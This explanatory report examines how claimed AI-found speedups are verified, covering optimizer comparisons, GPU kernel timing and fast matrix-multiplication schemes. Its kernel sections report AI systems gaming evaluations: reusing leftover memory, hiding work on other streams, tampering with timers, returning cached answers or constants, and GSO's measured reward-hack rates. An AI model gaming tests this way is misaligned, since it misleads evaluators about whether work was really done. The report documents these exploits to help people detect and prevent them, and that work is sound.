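Lion is an optimizer, a rule that adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers inside it, during training. The standard one for language models is AdamW. For each weight w it keeps a running average m of the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness in which the error grows, and a running average v of the gradient's square. Leaving out minor corrections, each step is

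w ← w − η · ( m / √v + λ·w )

The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and the weight decay λ pulls every weight towards zero. The people training the model have to choose both, along with several other settings such as the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each step.

Lion replaces the fraction by a sign:

w ← w − η · ( sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g) + λ·w )

where g is the latest gradient. Apart from the decay, every weight moves by the same amount, up or down. Lion doesn't need v, so it stores one extra number per weight where AdamW stores two. By Ranganath's figures, that saves about 4 gigabytes for every billion weights if the numbers have 32 bits.

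In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) at Google found the Lion optimizer by evolving programs, without a language model. The search started from AdamW, written as a few lines of code. It inserted, deleted and altered lines at random and scored each new program on a training job that took under 20 minutes on one chip. Each search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The researchers then tested the promising ones on larger and larger jobs, and simplified the winner by removing lines that made no difference.

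Lion's reported advantage over AdamW can't be explained simply by a neglected baseline. "Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms", which introduced Lion, compares the full search with one that could change only the constants in AdamW. The restricted search got four times as much computing, but the full search still did clearly better. For the final tests, the paper tunes the learning rate and weight decay of both methods.

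Chen and colleagues reported that Lion needed up to 5× less computing to train image classifiers, up to 2.3× less for image generators and up to 2× less for language models. The 5× comes from a smaller network trained with Lion that matched a larger one trained with AdamW on one version of an image test. On two other versions the saving was 3×. The 2× comes from a model with 731 million weights and a fairly small academic dataset. When they trained models of up to 7.5 billion weights on a much larger collection of text, Lion made no difference to how well the models predicted the text, though the Lion models did slightly better on a set of language tasks. They listed the lack of improvement in prediction among Lion's limitations and suggested that optimizers matter less when the data is plentiful and good.

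### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study first released in 2025, tested AdamW, Lion and nine other optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. Many of the papers introducing these optimizers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

Several of those papers used AdamW baselines with settings from the published GPT-3 recipe. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A new optimizer could therefore beat this baseline by 2× and still be no better than AdamW with a corrected learning rate.

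To give every optimizer a fair chance, the researchers tuned each one separately in six combinations of model size and amount of data. They tried a range of values for one setting while holding the others fixed, kept the best value if it clearly helped, moved on to the next setting, and repeated the cycle until nothing improved. For larger runs, they re-tuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale, and for the 1.2-billion-weight models, they extrapolated the settings from smaller models. As a check, they ran the full procedure for AdamW at the largest size and found that the extrapolated settings were almost as good.

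They measured speed in data. For each model size they fitted a curve to AdamW's final error,

L(D) = α·D^(−B) + β

where D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training run and α, B and β are constants. If another optimizer reaches some error with D_new tokens, the curve gives the number D_AdamW that AdamW would need to reach the same error, and the speedup is D_AdamW / D_new.

No optimizer did better than 1.4×. The best ones, including Muon and Soap, treat the weights as whole matrices instead of separate numbers. Their advantage was largest on the smallest models and fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion weights, where it no longer led to better scores on language tasks. The 1.1× figure overstates the time saved because it counts only tokens, and each step of these methods takes up to 10% longer than a step of AdamW in a good implementation. With steps 10% longer, a 1.1× gain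 in tokens would save no time.

Lion performed close to AdamW, at worst about 5% slower and sometimes slightly faster, but the gap widened as the models grew. This is far below the 2× figure from 2023. Lion is still useful because it needs less memory, and Chen and colleagues had measured its steps as 2% to 15% faster than those of its rivals. If Lion needs 5% more tokens but its steps are that much faster, the same progress would take between 3% more and nearly 10% less time. The two measurements come from different tasks and machines, so this is only a rough estimate, but a comparison in tokens alone clearly leaves out much of Lion's benefit.

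Giving each method the same tuning effort makes the comparison fair to new methods as well as old ones. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6, against about 0.1 for AdamW, so using AdamW's value for both would have handicapped Lion.

Wen and colleagues also found that results from the middle of a run can mislead. The learning rate usually falls towards zero in the last phase of training, and the error drops quickly during that phase. Methods respond differently to it, so their error curves can cross, sometimes more than once. Some settings also produce fast early progress that then levels off. A method that leads halfway through a run may therefore have lost its lead by the end.

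One of their cases shows that a carefully tuned baseline can still be misleading. The developers of the Sophia optimizer had tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but their software did not shuffle the training text completely, which made the best rate look much lower than it normally is. With full shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models with fewer than half a billion weights. Readers of the original paper could not have spotted the problem from its description of the tuning.

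A smaller comparison from the Fraunhofer Institute supports this. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget*, Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 2.7 billion weights with AdamW, Lion and Sophia, and all three gave broadly similar results. Lion took the fewest GPU hours, but the models trained with AdamW did best on language tasks. The researchers suspect that inventors have a "familiarity advantage" because, after months of work on their own method, they tune it better than other people's, without intending to mislead.

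Their own comparison has gaps, though. They didn't have enough computing power to repeat the runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance. On small models, they searched for the best learning rate and one other setting for each method, plus a third setting for Sophia, with 365 combinations per search, but they did not tune weight decay. The best weight decay values for Lion and AdamW were far apart in the Stanford study, so this may have hurt Lion's results.

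### Where careful comparisons disagree

Two studies can tune every optimizer carefully and still rank them differently. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models over roughly 30,000 GPU hours, an effort comparable to the Stanford group's, and arrived at a different ranking. Their two best methods were AdEMAMix and MARS, both relatives of AdamW. MARS beat Muon in their tests but lost to it in the Stanford group's.

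Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. The other group's most thoroughly tuned experiments used batches of about 20,000 or 130,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. AdEMAMix and MARS smooth out gradient noise, which is greater in small batches. Wen and colleagues also think the other group's learning rates were too low on its larger models. Their explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the dispute, and they describe it as an initial investigation. The larger batches are probably more relevant to large training runs, because each step has to keep many chips busy.

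In the same study, Lion's performance against AdamW depended strongly on the setting. On a model with 124 million weights, Lion did badly with the smallest batches but beat AdamW with batches 16 times as large. A longer warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, also put it ahead in one test. On the largest models, with 720 million weights, it fell behind again despite big batches. A researcher could support almost any opinion of Lion with a single fair, well-tuned experiment from this study, but both groups found it behind AdamW on the larger models.

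Wen and colleagues praise Soap's developers as among the few who tuned AdamW independently, and found their claimed speedup of 1.4× closer to the truth than most. Yet when Semenov and colleagues trained a model of 583 million weights, Soap beat AdamW under settings close to those in the Soap paper, but AdamW won when they used a stronger weight decay and let the learning rate fall further by the end of training. The Soap paper's settings came from popular public code, so many other papers may share them.

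The shrinking gains are not inevitable either. In June 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, by an overlapping group (Wen, Dang and colleagues), introduced Hyperball, which replaces weight decay. Hyperball fixes the size of each step and, after the step, rescales each weight matrix to its original size. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, again measured in tokens, whereas plain Muon was about 10% faster. The gain also grew with longer training runs. That matters because developers often train models for much longer than these experiments did, and because Muon already has some large-scale users, discussed in a later section.

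A gain of 20% to 30% would cut the training tokens needed by 17% to 23%, which would save a lot of money on a large run. The evidence is weaker at larger sizes. A model of 8 billion weights also finished with a lower error than its AdamW baseline, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so it is unclear how well they tuned the baseline. On a public benchmark where plain Muon had been tuned, Muon with Hyperball needed the same 3,325 steps to reach almost the same error, 3.278 against 3.279. That test is much smaller than the 1.2-billion-weight runs, and Hyperball may well help only on longer ones. The next thing to look for is a comparison at several billion weights with both methods fully tuned.

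## Checking that the speed and correctness tests are sound

A comparison against a fair baseline is still misleading if the timer is wrong or the new program doesn't do the job. Human programmers make both mistakes too, but an automated search is more likely to turn them into publicized results because it keeps whatever scores best. The best-known example is Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that had to retract its claimed speedups.

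### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana announced its AI CUDA Engineer, named after Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, on 20 February 2025. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models translated KernelBench's 250 PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels and then evolved them, sampling 40 kernels for each task. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that common operations ran 10 to 100 times as fast as in PyTorch. The median speedup in the company's paper was far lower, at 1.34× over all 250 tasks and 1.52× over the 186 on which the system at least matched PyTorch.

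Sakana had published more than 17,000 kernels, so outsiders could test them. One outsider, who posts as main_horse, timed a kernel with a listed speedup of 150× and found that it took about three times as long as PyTorch. Two days after the announcement, Sakana thanked main_horse and apologized to readers in a statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) reproduces. Sakana explained that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and that it could also exploit some of the benchmark's tasks. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later expected gains "closer to the 10% to 100% level" (a speedup of 1.1× to 2×), according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

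The statement doesn't explain the memory exploit, but Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, describes a common one. The evaluation code runs the PyTorch program first, which leaves the correct answer in a block of GPU memory. When the new kernel allocates memory for its output, it can receive the same block with the old numbers still in it. If the kernel then does nothing, the evaluation code still reads the correct answer from the block and records a time close to zero.

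One commentator on the Scrapbox page defended Sakana, arguing that such a flaw can be detected only after the fact. But according to Halfacree's original article, the company had already thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run, so it knew this could happen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had also caught the problem on the same benchmark. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published six days before Sakana's announcement, reports that METR's researchers inspected their agents' kernels by hand and removed one that was "way too fast". They attributed its speed to reused memory.

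Exploits in the tasks themselves are less obvious, because the kernels can give correct answers. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), from a largely overlapping group at Sakana, printed the code of a kernel with a speedup of 124×. The task was a long calculation that ended in a softmax, an operation that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to 1. In this task the list had only one number, so its share was always 1 and the calculation gave the same result for every input. The kernel writes that constant. Its code still contains the long calculation but never uses the result, so the compiler can delete it. Another task, for which the February paper had listed a speedup of 112×, rescaled groups of numbers to have a mean of zero and then averaged them all, which gives approximately zero whatever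 the input.

A third kernel, which multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, did all the necessary work and was 51 times as fast as PyTorch. The problem was the baseline, which built the full diagonal matrix, including the zeros, and multiplied by every entry.

Lange, Sun and colleagues reran their improved system on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13×. The average fell to 1.49× after they excluded more than 80 tasks they considered contaminated. They excluded most of these only because a language model had judged the PyTorch program inefficient, so the drop doesn't measure cheating alone.

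The replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several sets of inputs and starting weights, times it in more than one way, and includes the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. The best kernels reached a speedup of 2.5× on forward passes and less on backward passes. The researchers also used language models to screen kernels before the GPU test. The models' judgments were correct about 73% to 82% of the time, which is accurate enough to save computing time but not to replace the test.

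### How to time a GPU kernel

A GPU runs separately from the CPU that gives it instructions, so timing the line of code that launches a kernel doesn't time the kernel itself. A sound measurement takes seven steps, and skipping any of them can produce a false result.

1. Warm up. The first runs include one-off work such as compiling the program and reserving memory. Without warm-up runs, whichever program goes first looks slow, and that is often the baseline.
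2. Wait for the GPU. The CPU puts a kernel in a queue and moves on to the next instruction immediately. A timer that stops at that point measures only the queuing, a few microseconds, even if the kernel runs for a second. The program must therefore synchronize, meaning that the CPU waits until the GPU has finished, or the GPU must record the start and end times itself. A GPU can also have several queues, called streams, and a timer on one stream misses work on another. METR discarded 17 solutions because they used extra streams.
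3. Clear the cache. A GPU keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory. If a test repeats a kernel on the same input, the data may still be there, and the kernel looks faster than it would inside a model, where other kernels use the cache in between.
4. Fix the clock speed. A GPU speeds up and slows down with its temperature and power use. If the old program runs on a hot chip and the new one on a cool chip, the difference looks like a speedup.
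5. Make the problem large enough. Suppose that launching a kernel takes 5 microseconds and that two kernels then run for 2 microseconds and 1. The second is twice as fast, but the measured speedup is 7/6, or 1.17×. The error can also go the other way, because a program that merges several launches into one gains far more on a tiny input than on a realistic one. The Stanford lab found dozens of KernelBench problems that ran for only microseconds and enlarged them to take 1 to 15 milliseconds.
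6. Repeat the runs and give an interval. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ and each program runs n times, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±1.96·σ·√(2/n). With σ at 2% and one run each, that is ±5.5%, so random variation can easily look like a 2% gain. With 50 runs each it is ±0.8%.
7. Use the geometric mean to combine speedups on different problems into one score. The arithmetic mean can show a gain where there is none.

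Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) publish an unusually complete timing procedure in *SOL-ExecBench*, a kernel benchmark from Nvidia. They do 10 warm-up runs and 50 timed runs, repeat this three times and report the mean. Before every timed run, they overwrite the cache with 256 megabytes of zeros and copy the kernel's inputs to new memory addresses. They lock the clock of Nvidia's B200 chip at 1,500 MHz. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use 25 warm-up runs and report the median of 100 timed runs in *KernelBenchX*, a benchmark released in May 2026.

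These choices make results repeatable, but they don't reproduce every condition of real use. Locking the clock below its usual speed slows arithmetic but not memory, which can change how a kernel limited by arithmetic compares with one limited by memory. Clearing the cache is too strict if, in a real model, the previous kernel has just left the data there. The interval in step 6 assumes that the runs are independent. If the chip warms up gradually, 50 runs in a row share much of the same error, so alternating between the old program and the new one is better.

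Experienced programmers also make mistakes in these tests. In *The kernels that were there*, kyrieblunders describes timing a kernel with a CUDA graph, a recording of kernel launches that the GPU can replay quickly. The graph recorded one stream while the kernel ran on another, so the replay contained no work and took 2.5 microseconds. The correctness check still passed because the warm-up runs had left the right answer in memory. The time exposed the error because it implied a data rate of 27 terabytes per second, roughly 50 times what the chip's memory could deliver.

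Lin and colleagues found nearly the same fault in a kernel submitted by an AI agent and classified it as an exploit. Whether the fault was a mistake or a trick doesn't matter when judging a speedup. The US standards agency NIST argued similarly in November 2025 that a loophole spoils the measurement in an AI evaluation whenever the solution departs from what the evaluator intended, regardless of what the model understood.

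### The least time the hardware allows

The check that exposed the 2.5-microsecond result works for any kernel. Suppose a job needs F arithmetic operations and has to move B bytes to or from the chip's main memory. If the chip can do at most P operations and move at most W bytes per second, the job takes at least

T_min = max(F / P, B / W)

The formula takes the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can calculate and move data at the same time. If a reported time is below T_min, the timer is wrong, the kernel has skipped some work, or it has done the job with fewer operations or less data than the formula includes.

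The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on Nvidia's H100. This requires 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, multiplications and additions, which take 0.139 milliseconds at the chip's peak rate of 990 trillion per second. Reading two matrices and writing a third moves 3 × 4,096² × 2 bytes, or about 100 megabytes, which takes 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The longer of these times, 0.139 milliseconds, is the minimum possible running time. The lab recommends looking closely at any kernel that approaches this limit, since real kernels never use the chip perfectly.

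Dividing the baseline's time by T_min gives the largest possible speedup. KernelBench's enlarged ReLU problem takes 6.97 milliseconds on an H100. If its input has the 4,096 × 393,216 numbers mentioned earlier, at 4 bytes each, a kernel has to read and write 12.9 gigabytes, which takes at least 3.8 milliseconds. A kernel that does all this reading and writing could be at most about 1.8 times as fast as the baseline, so this check would have ruled out the 374× ReLU kernel without anyone reading its code.

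New algorithms need more care because they may legitimately use fewer operations. One round of Strassen's method replaces eight multiplications of smaller blocks with seven, which would lower the arithmetic limit in the matrix example to about 0.12 milliseconds, ignoring the extra additions. A time of 0.13 milliseconds would then be possible in principle, so F has to be the operation count of the algorithm that ran. The memory limit is harder to avoid, since almost any method has to read its inputs and write its outputs. A kernel can still reduce this traffic somewhat if the data contain many zeros or repeated values.

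The check is also much weaker for long programs. *SOLAR* (2026) presents a tool that calculates these limits from PyTorch code. On KernelBench, PyTorch takes on average 4.3 times the minimum time for single operations, 21.6 times for chains of operations, and 54.6 times for whole networks. A fake 20× speedup would therefore exceed the limit for a typical single operation but not for a typical network.

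SOL-ExecBench builds these limits into its scores. "SOL" stands for speed of light, the name that Nvidia's engineers use for the hardware limit. The benchmark has 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. If T_k is the new kernel's time and T_b the baseline's, the score is

S = (T_b − T_min) / ((T_k − T_min) + (T_b − T_min))

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. Suppose a new kernel cuts the time from 100 microseconds to 50. It scores 0.86 if the limit is 40 microseconds but 0.68 if the limit is 5, because it could still be made much faster. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than ten times as long as the hardware limit.

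The score is a better guide to how much work remains than to practical value. With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 95, a kernel that takes 96 scores 0.83 but saves only 4% of the time. Scores from different releases of the benchmark also aren't comparable. Nvidia's own optimizing agents reached a median of 0.73 when PyTorch was the baseline. Lin and colleagues then made the agents' kernels the new baseline wherever they beat PyTorch, so those kernels would now score 0.5. Nvidia hasn't released that baseline, so outsiders can't recalculate the scores. For someone checking a claimed speedup, the most useful part of the design is that any kernel faster than T_min triggers an audit.

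### Picking a winner from noisy timings

Even sound timings vary slightly from run to run, and picking the fastest of many candidates can make that variation look like progress. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates that are all exactly as fast as the baseline, and it times each one once with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2%. On average, the lowest of the 1,000 timings will be 3.24 standard deviations below the true time, so that candidate will appear to take about 6.5% less time than the baseline.

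| Equally fast candidates | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Apparent saving with one run each | Apparent saving with 50 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.7% | 1.1% |

The last column assumes independent runs, which reduce the error of the average from 2% to about 0.28%. More runs reduce the bias but don't remove it. To remove it, a team can time the winner again on fresh runs, together with the baseline. The errors in these runs are unrelated to why the candidate was chosen, so a winner that was only lucky will show no gain on average. The published figure has to come from runs that weren't used to choose the winner, so a team that re-times its ten best candidates and reports the fastest result brings back part of the bias.

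Picking the fastest candidate also exaggerates the gain when some candidates really are better. Suppose true running times vary with a standard deviation of 1% and each measurement adds an error of 2%. The measured times then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or 2.24%, and the fastest of 1,000 candidates appears to save about 7.2%. On average, only a fifth of that saving, about 1.4%, is real, because true differences account for a fifth of the variance. An announcement based on the original timings would overstate the improvement fivefold.

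METR set a 2% threshold for counting a problem as sped up, to avoid counting noise. Its agents made up to 300 attempts at each problem. If all 300 were exactly as fast as the original and the timing error were only 1%, the best attempt would appear about 2.9% faster and pass the threshold. This selection bias could inflate the count of small successes, but it can't explain the average speedup of 1.81× that METR reported for its agent with OpenAI's o3-mini. It matters most for gains of a few percent, which are common in software that engineers have already tuned heavily.

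Errors in correctness tests also matter more when a search tries many programs. If a test wrongly passes one broken program in 1,000, a single broken program has a 0.1% chance of passing, but a search that tries 1,000 independent broken programs has a 63% chance that at least one will pass. The search is likely to keep a broken program that passes if it runs faster by skipping necessary work.

### Exploits that pass the tests

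The Stanford lab lists two common exploits besides reused memory and work on the wrong stream. Some models call an existing library routine instead of writing a kernel, and others write a kernel but never run it. These programs can give correct answers and may be fast enough to be useful, but they aren't evidence that the model can write kernels.

In version 0.1, the lab repaired tasks whose answers barely depended on their inputs and added an option to draw test inputs from several distributions. It still recommends reading the code of any kernel with a very high score, because models find new exploits after each repair.

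The permitted error matters as much as the test inputs. KernelBench originally accepted answers within 0.01 of the correct value. If every correct value lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel can pass by returning only zeros. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks because they had this flaw or were otherwise too easy to cheat on.

Wang and colleagues test each kernel on ordinary random numbers and again with occasional values made 50 times as large. One faulty kernel they describe was supposed to average the exponentials of its input numbers. It processed the numbers in blocks and filled the empty places in the last block with zeros. The exponential of zero is 1, so each empty place added 1 to the total. The error disappears when the numbers fill the last block exactly, so a test at only one input size could miss it. Other kernels pass every test in isolation but fail inside a full model, which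 a later section covers.

Cheating is common enough that a benchmark has to plan for it. In preparing SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as reward hacks. The largest group, 259 kernels, used lower precision than the task required and converted the answer back. Some users would accept the lower precision, so this is the least clear-cut kind of cheating they found. Another 134 tampered with functions such as the timer, 100 hid work on other GPU streams, and 67 saved an answer from the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs. The benchmark now moves the data to new memory addresses between runs, checks whether the timing functions have been altered, and has a language model read every submission. Nvidia staff also review any kernel proposed as a new baseline.

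The problem extends beyond kernels. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in the command line. Leading models could cheat on 323 of them, or 16%, given only the task description. The 16% is the share of tasks with a usable loophole, not how often models cheat in normal use.

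GSO, which asks models to speed up real software projects, measured how often they reward hack. GPT-5 judged each change several times by comparing it with the tests and an expert's solution, and the majority verdict counted. This detector was tuned by checking hundreds of its verdicts by hand. On average, about 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks, and 18% of attempts were hacks that also passed the correctness tests. For the worst models, such as OpenAI's o3, up to 30% of attempts were hacks that passed.

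Most of those hacks didn't count as successes, because GSO also requires at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. With that condition, the rate fell to between 1% and 5%. This was still enough to move o3 from second to sixth when the team adjusted the rankings for hacking.

One of GSO's cases shows how a wrong program can pass reasonable-looking tests. A data library can fetch rows about 100 times faster if their numbers are consecutive, and the expert's solution checks every number. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a version that checks only the first, middle and last. If a user asks for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, all three checks succeed and the program returns rows 0 to 4, which includes row 3 instead of row 7. The tests missed this error because they used consecutive, reversed and random row numbers, and random ones almost never pass all three checks.

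Another case is harder to classify. GPT-5 sped up the exponential function for 16-bit numbers by storing the answers for all 65,536 possible inputs in a table. The answers can be correct, and such tables are a well-established technique. The GSO team counted it as a hack because it replaced the library's public function with a version that speeds up only the case some of the tests measured. The team acknowledges that the boundary between a hack and a legitimate optimization can be ambiguous, so a published rate of hacking depends partly on the rules for what counts. Someone deciding whether to use the faster program can avoid that question by running both the old and new programs on their own data and comparing every answer.

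## Converting operation counts into running time

New algorithms are often announced with an operation count but no running time. A mathematician can prove the count once, and it doesn't depend on timing measurements. But running time is what matters to users, and operations differ widely in how long they take. A processor takes several times as long to do a division as a multiplication, and an H100 can do hundreds of multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one number from main memory. Matrix multiplication is the best-studied case, because AI systems have broken records there and engineers have been trying to make the theoretically faster methods practical since 1969.

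### The 4 × 4 records

The school method uses 8 multiplications to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, and Strassen's method uses 7. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. If a scheme needs R multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, nesting it k levels deep takes R^k multiplications for n × n matrices, where n = 4^k. This count grows as n^(log₄ R).

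| Scheme | 4 × 4 | Growth | 4,096 × 4,096 | Works for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | n³ | 68.7 billion | all numbers |
| Strassen applied twice (1969) | 49 | n^2.81 | 13.8 billion | all numbers |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | n^2.79 | 12.2 billion | complex numbers, later also rationals |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | n^2.78 | 10.8 billion | arithmetic modulo 2 |

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searches for such schemes by playing a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers that encodes what a matrix multiplication computes. Each move subtracts a pattern that corresponds to one multiplication and loses the player one point, and the game ends when every number is zero. Any finished game gives a correct scheme, and the shortest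 game gives the scheme with the fewest multiplications.

The scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications works only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so it can't be used to speed up neural networks. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor did not get below 49 for this size, but it found more than 14,000 essentially different schemes with 49 multiplications, where people had known only one. It also cut the count for multiplying a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

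AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication scheme needed complex numbers, so Davis objected that it saved nothing on real matrices. Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon found a way to transform it into a scheme with only rational coefficients. The new scheme works in any number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0, so Davis's objection no longer applies to the record, though it still applies to AlphaEvolve's original scheme.

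The number 48 is also older than the headlines suggest. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd published a trick based on the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

Each entry of a 4 × 4 product is a sum of four terms, so it takes two multiplications of the first kind, or 32 for all 16 entries. The products x₁x₂ depend only on the row and the products y₁y₂ only on the column, so each set adds 8 multiplications, for a total of 48. However, the identity holds only if x₂y₂ = y₂x₂, which is generally false for matrices, so Winograd's trick can't be nested by replacing the entries with blocks. The 48-multiplication result from 2025 is a record for schemes that allow nesting, and only those schemes lower the growth rate.

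One level of the new scheme uses 2.0% fewer multiplications than Strassen's algorithm (1 − 48/49). A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix allows six levels, since 4⁶ = 4,096, and six levels use 11.6% fewer (1 − (48/49)⁶). Nobody runs six levels, though, for reasons mostly unrelated to the number of multiplications.

### Why practical code stops after one or two levels

Strassen's method pays for the missing multiplication with extra additions. One level replaces the full product by 7 half-size products and 18 half-size additions. Counting every multiplication and addition, the totals are

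school method: 2n³ − n²

one level of Strassen: 7n³/4 + 11n²/4

The second total is lower as soon as n exceeds 15. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) gives the same threshold, n = 16, but lists sizes from 896 to 20,000 as the points where published CPU and GPU programs began to show any gain. The paper attributes these larger thresholds to the extra reading and writing of intermediate matrices.

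On the H100 from the previous section, multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes at least 0.139 milliseconds of arithmetic. One level of Strassen saves an eighth of that, or 0.017 milliseconds. If a program does each of Strassen's 18 additions as a separate step, each addition reads two 2,048 × 2,048 blocks and writes a third, which moves 25 megabytes. Together the additions move 453 megabytes, which takes 0.135 milliseconds at the chip's full memory speed, far more than the 0.017 milliseconds saved. For n × n matrices, the arithmetic saved grows as n³ and the memory traffic as n², so this version would break even when n is about 32,000.

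Good code does much better than that by merging the additions into the multiplication kernel, so the intermediate blocks never go to main memory. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *FalconGEMM* why this is hard. A single half-size product contributes to several blocks of the result, so different parts of the chip try to update the same block at once and have to wait for each other. A programmer also has to redo the work for every chip, number format and scheme, and Zhu, Cao and colleagues estimate that there are millions of possible variants.

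Multiplications become less efficient as the blocks shrink. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured this on an H100 with 8-bit integers, at the matrix sizes of one layer of Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights. Eight half-size products took 1.10 times as long as the full-size product with the paper's own kernel, and 1.13 times as long with Nvidia's library. Strassen's method uses seven half-size products instead of eight, so its multiplications take 7/8 × 1.10 = 0.96 of the original time, or 0.99 with Nvidia's library, not counting the extra additions.

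Specially optimized kernels took 0.925 of the standard kernel's time with one level of Strassen and 0.894 with two. Based on multiplication counts alone, the figures would have been 0.875 and 0.766. The second level removed another eighth of the multiplications but reduced the time by only about 3%. A third level would work on blocks half as wide. More levels can help where arithmetic is slow compared with memory. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) mentions a GPU version with up to four levels in 64-bit arithmetic.

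One step of AlphaEvolve's 4 × 4 scheme corresponds to two levels of Strassen's, so code that stops after two levels could use it only once. It would then save 2% of the multiplications rather than 12%, and the overall saving would be smaller unless the new scheme needs as few additions as Strassen's.

Rounding is another reason to stop the recursion early. Strassen's method adds blocks from different parts of a matrix and later subtracts them again, and rounding in between can erase a small number. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.1 rounds to 1,000, and subtracting 1,000 then leaves 0 instead of 0.1. More levels of recursion mean more of these errors. Schemes with the same number of multiplications can differ in accuracy, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a more accurate version of the 48-multiplication scheme. Whole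 numbers avoid rounding, but the sum of two 8-bit numbers may need nine bits, which does not fit the format that the chip multiplies fastest.

Chip designers have also favored the school method of matrix multiplication. Tensor Cores are built for it, while the extra additions in methods such as Strassen's run on the slower general-purpose cores. But *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* describes circuits with Strassen's method built in, which need fewer multipliers by a factor of 8/7 for each level of recursion and little additional hardware. If a company chose to make such a chip, the lower operation count would save chip area.

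### Searching for speed directly

DeepMind also ran AlphaTensor with a reward based on running time. The system timed each finished algorithm on an Nvidia V100 GPU or a Google TPU, and faster algorithms scored higher. DeepMind's announcement put the gain for large matrices at 10% to 20% over the algorithms commonly used on the same hardware. That is a respectable gain on an operation that engineers have tuned for decades, and it did not depend on the 47-multiplication record. Fawzi and colleagues found many schemes that use the same number of multiplications but have different numbers of zero coefficients. More zeros mean fewer additions, so these schemes could differ in speed.

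FalconGEMM, a system from Tencent and several partners, automatically writes kernels for many fast schemes, including ones that AlphaTensor discovered. For each matrix shape, it uses a model of the chip to choose between these schemes and the school method. Zhu and colleagues report that it beats the standard libraries by 7.6% to 17.9% on two Nvidia GPUs and two types of CPU. It beats earlier implementations of fast schemes, including AlphaTensor's, by 12% to 56%, which suggests that much of the schemes' benefit had been lost in implementation. In many tests it runs faster than the chip's theoretical peak for the school method, which is possible because it does fewer operations.

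With FalconGEMM, three large models processed their prompts 11% to 18% faster. Prompt processing is the favourable case for reducing multiplications, because the model handles many words at once and the matrices are large. When a model writes its answer one word at a time for a single user, the chip spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so doing fewer multiplications saves almost no time.

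### The asymptotic results of autumn 2026

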